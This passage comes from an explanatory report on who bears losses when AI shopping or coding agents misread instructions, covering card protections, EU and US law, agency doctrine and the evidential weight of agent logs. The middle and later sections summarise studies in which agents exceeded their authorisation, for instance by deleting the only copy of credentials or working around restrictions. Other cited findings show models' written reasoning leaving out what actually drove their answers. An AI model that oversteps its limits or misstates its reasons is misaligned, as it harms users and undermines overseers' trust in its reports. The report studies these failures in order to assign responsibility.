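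American Express' *The next generation of commerce* summarizes the terms of the protection, which applies to U.S. credit cards issued by two American Express companies. The agent must be registered with American Express and built to work with its developer kit. It must also send American Express the cardholder's "authenticated purchase intent", a verified record of what the cardholder wanted the agent to buy. An eligible error is a purchase that deviates from that record. If a return is possible, the cardholder must first start one with the merchant. American Express then covers the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error.

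The firm's claim over the toner order would depend almost entirely on what the record contained. If it named the usual cartridge and the regular supplier, the substitute would clearly deviate from it, and the firm could claim the whole $305. If it allowed "office supplies up to $500", the substitute would not deviate from it, and the firm would have no claim. If it repeated the manager's words, the claim could succeed or fail. American Express may reject a claim when the intent is subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. "Usual" is easier to check than "best", but only if somebody looks at the firm's past orders.

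American Express therefore intends to pay for errors it can verify, but the cardholder may still bear the doubtful ones. That would be almost the opposite of the view that the provider should pay when nobody can show what was authorized. The money would also come from American Express rather than the agent's provider, at least at first. There is nothing in the summary about whether American Express would try to recover it from the provider.

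It also does not mention whether the merchant keeps its $305. American Express acts as the cardholder's bank, the network and the merchant's bank, so it could absorb the loss or pass it to the merchant without negotiating with another bank. In its announcement, American Express expects merchants to benefit from fewer disputes and chargebacks, but a merchant that shipped exactly what the agent ordered would want a commitment that it can keep the payment.

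The promise may cost American Express little at first. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that relatively few people were using agents to buy things. The company also reserves the right to change the terms at any time.

### What providers promise

Desai and Riedl expected providers to disclaim perfect performance in their terms of service, and OpenAI has done so. Under its general terms of use in 2025, OpenAI offered its services "as is" and capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was higher. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap would be $240, which is less than the toner order.

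Those terms are older than ChatGPT Wallet, which requires users to approve each purchase. That approval gives OpenAI another defense, since a user who approved the $260 cartridge can hardly blame OpenAI for buying it. If OpenAI later drops the approval step, it will lose that defense, and the disclaimer will matter more.

A court may refuse to enforce a cap on liability. European consumer law, for example, does not hold consumers to unfair standard terms. But few people will go to court over $305 to find out whether the cap is valid.

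### Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would regulate agents that make contracts for consumers. It would not protect the toner firm, which is a business, so suppose again that the manager is buying for a home printer.

Article 26 applies to companies that offer such agents to consumers, whether the agent belongs to a single shop or buys from many. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, explains the main rules. When consumers first use an agent, they must choose whether to confirm every contract it proposes, only those that meet criteria they set (such as a maximum price), or none. They can change this choice at any time.

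Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds that the company would have to confirm this choice to the consumer on a durable medium, which in EU law can be an email. The consumer would then hold a copy that the provider could not later edit. When the agent does ask for confirmation, it would first have to give basic information, including the price and the merchant's identity.

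A home user who had asked to confirm anything over $200 should therefore have seen the toner order before it went through. A user who had chosen no confirmation would have seen it only if the provider had something to gain. If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. Legal 500 says this makes autonomy "the privilege of the unconflicted". The rule would give European consumers part of the loyalty that Lee wants from shadow principals.

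The proposal leaves much open about who pays for a loss. Before it was published, CERRE, a European think tank, had pointed out that existing rules give little guidance on how to divide a loss between the consumer, the provider and the merchant. As Legal 500 and Dolejš describe it, Article 26 mainly covers settings, information and conflicts of interest, all matters to deal with before the purchase. They mention no rule on who repays a consumer whose agent has bought the wrong thing.

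A consumer could still have a claim if the provider broke one of these duties. Any breach would automatically be an unfair commercial practice, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the consumer could then seek the remedies for such practices. Those remedies include compensation under the directive that the act would replace. The Commission could also fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. A user would therefore have a fairly good case if the agent had skipped a required confirmation, but probably not if it had respected every setting and misread "usual".

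That user might do better with an existing right. EU consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, and the proposal's recitals confirm that using an agent does not waive consumer rights. The merchant would have to refund the $260, but not the extra cost of fast delivery if the consumer had expressly chosen it. It is unclear whether the agent's choice counts as the consumer's.

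Financial services fall outside Article 26, so the user who lost $10,000 to an agent's leveraged currency bet would probably get nothing from it.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal as a whole leaves people to protect themselves. The article concentrates on addictive features that users would have to switch off, but the objection seems to apply to agents too. Someone who picks "no confirmation" on the first day, just to get past the menu, has given the provider a record of that choice to use against them later.

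None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it entered into force.

### Product liability and California's law on autonomous AI

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, comes much closer to making a company bear the doubt. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But if the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective.

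The directive also helps a claimant who finds it excessively difficult to prove their case because the technology is complex. If the claimant shows that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm, the court presumes it. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but it cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability under the directive.

A rule like this for purchases would give supporters of the provider-pays view most of what they want. But the directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for professional purposes. It would not cover a home user who paid too much for toner. It would not cover PocketOS's lost data either, because PocketOS is a company and the data was for its business. A student could use the directive if a defective agent wiped their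 family photographs.

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have applied similar rules on evidence to claims based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

*Inherent and Emergent Liability Issues in LLM-Based Agentic Systems* (2025) explains that under American law, the supplier of a harmful product can be liable however careful it was, while a claim over a service usually requires proof that the supplier was careless. Providers will presumably describe their agents as services. Maarten Herbosch, whose work The Regulatory Review summarizes, would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, which treats AI as a product. The toner firm would gain little from having the agent treated as a product, because American courts generally do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses.

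Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The legislature passed the section in 2025 as Assembly Bill 316. The section does not list the kinds of harm it covers, so it could apply to financial loss.

But the law does not create a new claim or change the burden of proof. The toner firm would still need a claim in contract or negligence, and the provider could argue that it did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the manager was partly to blame.

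The law also applies to users. If a car-rental firm sued PocketOS in California over lost bookings, PocketOS could not defend itself by arguing that its coding agent had acted on its own.

### False claims, prices and small providers

If the provider pays whenever the facts are unclear, some users will deny approvals they gave. The risk is greater if courts also distrust logs that the agent's own software wrote, because an honest provider might then be unable to prove that the manager clicked "approve".

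The provider can reduce that risk by having a separate server record approvals. It can also insist on getting the goods back before it pays, much as American Express asks the cardholder to try a return first. Returning the goods removes most of the profit from a false claim about toner, but it doesn't deter a false claim about a concert ticket once the concert is over.

Higher prices are a more serious objection, though it is hard to know how much more. The estimate of 30 cents an order assumed that one order in a thousand would end in a dispute nobody could settle. At one in fifty, the cost would be about $6, and many people would rather buy toner themselves. Careful users would also pay for careless ones. A provider that wanted fewer disputes might stop its agent from buying at unfamiliar shops, which would hurt new merchants.

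Users might also become careless. A manager who expects a refund has less reason to type "original brand only". But to write that instruction, the manager would have had to foresee that the usual cartridge might be out of stock. The rule could leave part of the loss with users who could easily have been clearer. Under the $50 limit from Regulation Z, for example, the firm would bear $50 and the provider $255.

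A small provider may not be able to pay. A start-up can refund $305, but a few losses like the $10,000 currency bet could put it out of business, and its users would then get nothing. Lawmakers could require providers to carry insurance. This would protect users, but large companies could afford it more easily than small ones.

A refund rule would need an exemption for free software, similar to the Product Liability Directive's exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Suppose the firm had downloaded an open-source agent and run it on an office computer. The volunteers who wrote the program would never have seen the order, would have no records of it, and could not raise prices to cover refunds. The firm would hold the logs and choose the settings, so there would be little reason to make anyone else bear the doubt.

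## Whether written limits capture what the user meant

If the manager had signed a mandate for "office supplies, up to $500", the toner order would fit it. Supporters of mandates would therefore consider the order authorized, because they treat the signed limits as the authorization itself. An agency lawyer would treat the limits as evidence of what the manager authorized, to be weighed alongside the instruction, the firm's past orders and whatever else the agent knew.

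The two approaches usually give the same answer, but they differ when the written limits are wider than the instruction, as here, or narrower. If the manager signs a mandate for one supplier and later types "the printer's dead, get a cartridge from anywhere," an order from a new shop breaks the mandate but follows the manager's latest instruction.

The text should probably count for a lot in a dispute between the firm and the merchant, because the merchant never saw the manager's message. But the provider had the original instruction, so it is harder to see why a summary should replace it in a dispute between the provider and the firm. Goodwin expects agents to comply with the criteria that users select from a menu, and expects disputes to be about details those criteria don't cover.

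### How "the usual toner" becomes an order

The meaning of the instruction can change at several points before the agent pays, and each change would show up in a different record.

| Step | How the meaning can change | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The manager has one cartridge in mind but doesn't name it | The original message, past orders and earlier messages about toner |
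| Translation into limits | "The usual toner" becomes "office supplies, up to $500" | The original message next to the limits the manager approved |
| Ranking | Speed counts for more than price or a familiar seller | The offers the agent found and how it scored them |
| Substitution | A rule treats any cartridge that fits as equivalent | The regular supplier's answer about stock, and the substitution rule in force that day |
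| Order | Overnight delivery is added at checkout | The merchant's copy of the order |

The merchant normally has only the last of these records, though a mandate also gives it the approved limits. The provider keeps the records of ranking and substitution. A judge who had only the message and the order could see that the meaning had changed, but not at which step. The step matters because the manager could have corrected a bad translation before signing it, but not a substitution rule that never appeared on the screen.

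That chance is less useful than it seems, because under AP2 the shopping agent drafts the limits. The trusted surface, the protected approval screen, ensures that the manager signs the text on display, but it can't check whether that text matches what the manager meant. "Office supplies, up to $500" contains nothing false, so the manager would have to notice what is missing, such as the brand, the seller and the delivery speed. The provider may also prefer broad limits, since an agent with narrow ones stops more often and completes fewer orders.

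A manager's signature under limits the agent drafted is therefore weaker evidence of what the manager meant than a limit the manager typed. The signature would be stronger evidence if the draft stated the agent's reading in concrete terms, such as "Same cartridge as last time, from your regular supplier. If it is out of stock, buy any compatible one." Most managers who dislike compatible cartridges would object to the second sentence.

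Even a fairly simple translation can go wrong. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a program that uses an AI model to sort software tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting something, so that a user's plain-language rules can apply to them. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the program failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that the rules should have blocked, and stopped 4 percent that it should have let through. It also classified ten deliberately difficult tools ten times each, and gave five of them different labels on different runs. If a provider's translation is similarly unstable, the same instruction could produce different limits each time it is translated.

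### How the law reads an unclear instruction

Agency law has several ways to deal with unclear words, and they can point in different directions.

Implied authority depends on context, so the provider has a better argument for it if the manager approved compatible cartridges in March and June. But *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A court should probably give more weight to two deliberate purchases than to two quick approvals on a phone.

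FBT Gibbons also sees a difficulty in how models make inferences. A court can judge a human agent's inference against trade practice and shared experience, but when a ranking model infers that the firm is in a hurry, it is harder to trace that inference to anything the manager communicated.

A human agent who notices that an instruction is unclear, and can easily reach the principal, usually acts unreasonably by guessing instead of asking. This rule favors the firm, unless the printer had stopped and the manager was on a plane and couldn't be reached. The rule also assumes that the agent notices the doubt. A program that treats the two cartridges as interchangeable would not detect any ambiguity and so would not ask, although its provider can still be at fault for designing it that way.

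**Strict reading of powers of attorney.** A power of attorney is a document that lets one person act for another, and courts traditionally read it narrowly. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which a majority of states have enacted, an agent needs express permission to give away the principal's property or delegate the authority. The act covers agents that are people or organizations, so a court would have to extend its approach to software by analogy. It seems reasonable to read a mandate just as narrowly, since it is also a formal record that strangers rely on.

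A strict reading would not necessarily help the manager, because it can exclude unlisted extras but doesn't narrow a category that is too wide. A compatible cartridge is plainly an office supply, so it fits the mandate however narrowly a court reads it. The $45 for overnight delivery is more doubtful because the mandate doesn't mention it and the firm could have received the cartridge without it.

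If a contract term has two reasonable meanings, courts may choose the one that is worse for the party that wrote it, usually after other methods have failed. The manager wrote "usual" in the message, and the provider's software wrote "office supplies" in the mandate. The firm would therefore want to argue about the mandate, and the provider about the message. Even if the dispute is about the mandate, the rule may not help the firm much, because "office supplies" is broad rather than unclear. The rule also gives the firm no argument against the merchant, who wrote neither text.

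The conflict is clearest when the mandate is narrower than the firm's habits. Suppose the mandate lists only the original cartridge, but the firm has bought compatible ones in three of its last ten orders. Past dealings suggest that a substitute is acceptable, while a strict reading rules it out. The duty to ask seems the best way to resolve this, because the agent could find out which reading is right with a short question. A court could then use the other rules when the agent had a good reason not to ask. But asking settles little if the manager taps "yes" without reading the question.

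### How often agents go beyond their instructions

The best evidence in favor of written limits comes from coding agents. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents ordinary jobs in about 7,500 runs. In one job, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained junk files and the only copy of the login details for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted that copy.

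The researchers ran two versions of the jobs, which differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had allowed. In a paired comparison, the coding agent Claude Code never exceeded its scope with this statement, but did so in 17.1 percent of runs without it. The statement also helped with every other model that the researchers compared across agents. These agents mostly respected written boundaries. But the researchers had designed the traps, so they knew what the boundary had to cover, whereas the office manager would have had to think of substitutes before the usual cartridge ran out.

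The software around the model also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on which agent product used it. The product that asks before continuing had much lower rates than the more permissive ones. This somewhat supports a duty to ask, and holding providers responsible for how they design their agents.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested agents on a wider range of work, including shopping, travel and office tasks. They used 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority to build 286 tasks, each with a list of actions that the user had not authorized. They ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks. The agents took at least one of the listed actions in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs.

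The tasks came from known failures and put pressure on the agent to overstep, so the results do not mean that one in five ordinary errands goes wrong. Agents overstepped in 19.1 percent of the runs in which they completed the task, so completing the task is poor evidence that the agent followed instructions. More reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rate of overstepping. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5 percent) than under malicious instructions planted by an attacker (17.6 percent).

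Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that didn't. The result is encouraging, but the simulated user was designed to refuse any proposal outside the agent's authority, and real users are less reliable. The comparison also can't show that asking caused the difference, since agents that ask may be more careful in other ways.

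In both studies, the researchers decided in advance what was allowed, so neither measures how often an agent misreads a word like "usual". Even a clear limit is not always enough. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which its models worked around a restriction when they should have stopped.

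### Whether people read what they approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent that asked for permission as it went. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

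Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that a manager's fiftieth "yes" of the day is much weaker evidence of a decision than the first. An automatic check could help catch dangerous commands, but that is a different task from working out which cartridge a particular office prefers.

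Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and other errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. A second decided only on the actions that an AI model passed to them. The third first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action.

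When a prompt appeared for one of the seven extra actions, the first group approved it 40 percent of the time, the second 46 percent, and the third 67 percent. The third group saw prompts only for actions that their own rules had set to "ask", so the comparison isn't exact. The extra action most like the toner firm's delivery fee was $12 of travel insurance. The three groups approved it 35, 50 and 61 percent of the time, respectively.

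Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, probably because they thought it was useful. Under agency law, their approval would authorize the call even if the original request didn't cover it. It is harder to explain why people in the third group approved 24 of the 56 prompts they faced for actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

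What an approval screen shows also affects whether people approve requests that break a user's restriction. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. For example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file built from the raw invoices. Volunteers approved 55.0 percent of the forbidden requests with an ordinary prompt and 24.2 percent with a screen that repeated the user's restriction and spelled out the effect of the action.

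Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain log with the same facts brought approvals down to 32.5 percent, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. With the fuller screen, the median decision took about 33 seconds instead of 16, and volunteers approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 36 people working with a coding agent, found that participants readily noticed defects that made a test fail, but often remained confident while overlooking defects that caused no visible failure. A compatible cartridge that prints well is more like the second kind of defect, and the manager may not notice the change until the invoice arrives.

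Other users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the agent had acted with automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

### Whether judges would agree

Published figures suggest that judges largely agree on what an instruction covers. If they didn't, that would be a strong reason to rely on written limits. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a person checked 100 runs and agreed with the AI judge on 97 percent of the decisions about whether the agent had overstepped. In *iPrefBench (2026)*, a test of how well phone agents handle personal preferences, people and an AI judge agreed 95.7 percent of the time. Qu and colleagues had 50 of their samples labeled again and report a kappa of 0.73. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect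 agreement and 0 no better than chance.

These figures have little bearing on the toner dispute, because the judges had lists or rules to apply. Checking whether an agent did something on a list of forbidden actions is much easier than deciding whether "the usual toner" forbids a compatible cartridge. In the first two studies, only one person labeled each run, so their figures also don't show whether two people would agree.

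*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) measured how well reviewers agreed on which of 125 coding-agent actions need a person's review, and found a kappa of only 0.52. But the reviewers were AI models playing different people, and the paper leaves a study with human reviewers for later.

No published experiment appears to have given several people the same unclear instruction and asked whether it authorized a particular purchase. Researchers could easily run one by showing the toner order to a few hundred office managers and varying the price, the seller and the firm's past purchases. If nearly everyone thought the substitute was unauthorized, the argument that interpretation is too unpredictable would be much weaker. An even split would be good evidence for the mandate view, at least for instructions this short.

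### What each remedy costs the user

Narrower limits require more foresight from the user and sometimes prevent a useful purchase. With a mandate for only the usual cartridge, the office might have gone without toner until the supplier restocked. In Yan's study, the participants' "never" rules blocked 11 actions that their tasks required. People also seem reluctant to commit in advance, since the participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In 66 of the 140 cases, the participant had earlier given different answers to two examples of the same type of action, so no single "allow" or "never" rule could have matched both.

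**Confirmation above a threshold** is easy to understand but interrupts the user. A $200 threshold would have stopped the toner order, but it would let through a $170 compatible cartridge from an unknown shop. Goodwin's recommended pause for unusual merchants would fit this case better. But each added trigger means more prompts, and Anthropic's results suggest that people catch fewer problems as prompts accumulate.

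**Showing the agent's interpretation before it acts** gives the manager more to read. If thirty orders a week each took as long as a typical decision on the fuller screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, the manager would spend about 17 minutes a week on approvals instead of 8. Approving a plan instead of each step could reduce this time, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem (2026)* notes that some agents already allow it. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people do seem to engage with them. However, the approval may come too early. The manager could approve a sensible plan for the toner order in the morning, and the agent could discover at noon that the cartridge is out of stock.

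**A cancellation window** delays the action, and it works only if the user is paying attention. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions but did not test one. The agent could hold the toner order for 30 minutes and notify the manager, who would do nothing if the order was fine. A manager in a meeting might miss the notification, and the provider might then argue that silence meant consent. That argument should be weak, since a person can hardly accept terms they haven't seen. The delay is often worth it for deletions. The 48-hour delay that Railway introduced after the PocketOS incident would have given Crane time to stop the command. A cancellation window would be a poor choice for a currency trade, because the price can move while the user decides.

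For a routine purchase like toner, the agent would probably burden the manager least by confirming once what "usual" means, saving the answer, and asking again only when that cartridge is unavailable. The manager would then have answered one question on the day of the order.

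## What counts as proof in court, and who must supply it

Saving the manager's answer about what "usual" means only helps if someone can later prove the manager gave it. Suppose again that the provider has a signed log entry reading "User confirmed substitute cartridge", but the manager denies confirming anything.

A judge could start by presuming that the entry is true, because the signature is valid and software usually does what its developers intended. Without such a presumption, a shop suing over an unpaid bill might have to bring an engineer to court to testify that its clock was accurate. But the manager would then have to find a fault in the provider's software, which the provider can inspect and the manager can't. People also disagree about who should lose when the log no longer exists. The provider was in the best position to keep it, but courts normally decide against the side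 that had to prove the disputed fact, which may be the firm.

### How an agent's log becomes evidence

American federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence. A $305 dispute would not reach federal court, and small-claims judges and arbitrators usually apply evidence rules loosely or not at all. But most states have modeled their rules on the federal ones, so similar rules would govern a larger dispute, such as one over the PocketOS deletion.

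The provider first has to *authenticate* the log. Under Rule 901, it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the log is what the provider claims it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the provider can authenticate a system's output by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". For example, an engineer could explain that the software writes the entry whenever a user taps a certain button.

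An entry can pass this test and still be false. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written for the committee that proposes changes to these rules, describes the threshold for authenticity as significantly lower than the one for reliability. The wording of Rule 901(b)(9) does not clearly distinguish the two. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses whether to abolish the rule and cites a committee memo warning that doing so could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

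Since 2017 the provider has also been able to use a written certificate instead of a live witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that an electronic system produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person certifies that a copy of electronic data matches the original, usually by confirming that the two have the same hash. A matching hash proves that the copy is the same as the log, but any false entry in the log will also be in the copy. The provider must give notice before trial, and the firm can still object that the information is unreliable.

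Zhao and colleagues borrow a distinction from auditing standards between *occurrence* (the recorded events happened) and *completeness* (the record contains every event). A certificate under Rule 902(13) is mostly evidence of occurrence. If the software never logged the manager's "no, wait", an engineer could still truthfully certify the entries it did log.

The next obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. The federal rules define a statement as something a *person* asserts, so purely machine-made records usually fall outside the rule. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally reentering the United States said that border agents had arrested him in Mexico. The prosecution used a Google Earth image with a pin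 marking the agents' GPS coordinates. The Ninth Circuit held that the pin was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically, though a pin that a person had placed and labeled by hand would have been hearsay.

This distinction gives odd results for an AI agent. A human assistant's notebook entry saying "manager confirmed substitute" would be hearsay. If a language model writes the same sentence after reading the chat, the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply because no person has made a statement, even though the model can misread a chat as easily as an assistant can.

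Furman thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. The British peer Lord Arbuthnot, by contrast, told the House of Lords that "evidence derived from a computer is hearsay", in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions* (2026). His position seems closer to the reason for the rule, but if courts took it literally, even a till receipt would need an exception to be admitted.

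If a person supplied the information, the provider can try to use the business-records exception, Rule 803(6). It covers a record of a kind the business regularly makes and keeps, if the record was made at about the time of the event by someone with knowledge of it, or from information that person supplied. The firm can keep the record out by showing that its source or the circumstances in which it was made make it untrustworthy. A note saying "customer agreed to substitute" that a support employee typed a week after the complaint would be hard to admit under this rule.

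The manager's original message, "Reorder the usual toner", is easier to admit as evidence. It is an instruction, and the firm would offer it to show what the manager told the agent to do, not to prove that a statement in it is true.

### Proposed Rule 707

Some AI output resembles an expert's opinion. A human expert has to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, but a party might avoid that test by offering a program's conclusion without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to the program's output.

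According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment until February 2026. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee revised the text to cover "artificial intelligence", but did not send it forward. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, and the other side would have to receive notice.

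The rule would probably not cover the entry "User confirmed substitute cartridge", because a witness would need no expertise to testify to that fact. It would be more likely to cover an AI system's conclusion that the two cartridges are technically equivalent. The draft note to the rule would still be a good guide for a judge weighing any agent's log. It suggests considering what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system.

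No such rule is close to taking effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years away at the earliest. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Ontario may move sooner, since its civil rules committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) expected the text in November.

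The American committee also has a working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), which could matter more to the manager. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, would first have to produce evidence that could support a finding of fabrication. The item would then be admissible only if the party offering it showed that it was more likely than not authentic. The draft's definition of generative AI includes systems that create text, so the rule might cover a confirmation that a language model invented.

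The manager would need more than a bare accusation. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists signs that the committee's reporter has proposed as support for a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in custody, and independent evidence that contradicts the item. If the phone's message history contained no question from the agent at 2:03 p.m., the manager would have reasonable initial support for a challenge. The committee has seen few such challenges so far. In a January 2026 survey of federal judges, 15 of 931 respondents reported that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake.

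### A timestamp, an explanation and a replay

A court that admits a log must still decide how much of it to believe. An agent's records may include the time a server received an order, the agent's own explanation for placing it, and a replay an engineer ran after the complaint.

The timestamp deserves the most trust. Ordinary code produces it before anyone knows there will be a dispute, and it covers one narrow fact. A clock can still be wrong, or set to another time zone, but comparing the timestamp with the merchant's and bank's server records will usually reveal that. In the toner case, a timestamp could prove that the order went out at 2:05, two minutes after the alleged confirmation, but not that the manager confirmed anything.

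**The agent's explanation** is weaker evidence because a language model can give a plausible reason that was not the real one. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a note attributing one answer to a professor. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

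Those models are now old and were tested on quiz questions, not purchases, so the percentages are of little use for estimating how often a current shopping agent misstates its reasons. The results do show that a model's stated reasoning can read smoothly and still omit what changed the answer. An agent whose ranking favored a seller that pays commission could write that it chose the shop for its fast delivery. An explanation written after the complaint is even weaker evidence, because the complaint itself can shape the agent's answer, as may have happened with the PocketOS agent's confession.

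An explanation can still be a useful lead. If the agent writes that the regular supplier had no stock, someone can ask the supplier.

In **a replay**, an engineer gives the same model the same instruction and checks whether it buys the compatible cartridge again. But a model can respond differently to identical requests, even at the setting that should always select the most likely next word.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that one open-weight model gave 80 different answers when sent the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then diverged. They differed because servers process requests from many users in groups. The size of a group changes the order of some calculations and therefore how the computer rounds the numbers, and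 a tiny rounding difference can occasionally change the next word. Rewriting the relevant code made all 1,000 answers match but slowed the system.

Exact replay is therefore possible, but only if the provider has kept the exact version of the model and its settings, the hidden instructions, and everything the agent saw, including the supplier's stock page as it was that afternoon. Many toner disputes will start after some of these have changed.

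Even a perfect replay only shows what the software does with the inputs in the record. If the manager's "no, wait" is missing from the log, it will be missing from the replay too. But repeated replays can show a tendency. If the agent asks before substituting in 97 runs out of 100, it is somewhat more likely to have asked this manager. The firm could answer that this was one of the rare cases in which the agent didn't ask.

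A replay made for a lawsuit also usually won't qualify as a business record. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railroad engineer's statement about an accident as a business record, because the railroad's business was running trains and such reports were mainly useful in litigation. The provider would need someone to testify about how the replay worked, and an expert if the provider offered the result as an opinion.

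### The Post Office Horizon cases

The British Post Office's use of Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, shows the danger of presuming that software is right. After its introduction around 2000, Horizon reported many cash shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded that the subpostmasters who ran the branches make up the reported shortfalls, and it prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

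Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly and that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the record inaccurate. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the Law Commission recommended repealing this rule, and that courts now presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the other side shows that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on the record must prove that the software was working.

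A subpostmaster could rarely show that. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was convicted of stealing about £74,000 and sent to prison in 2010. Her lawyers had tried and failed to get more of Horizon's data. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

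Lee Castleton's case was civil, so it is closer to the toner dispute. The Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £26,000 at his branch in Yorkshire. The judge held in 2007 that, because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. Castleton had no lawyer at the trial. He lost, and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. In 2019, in a group action by subpostmasters, the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely.

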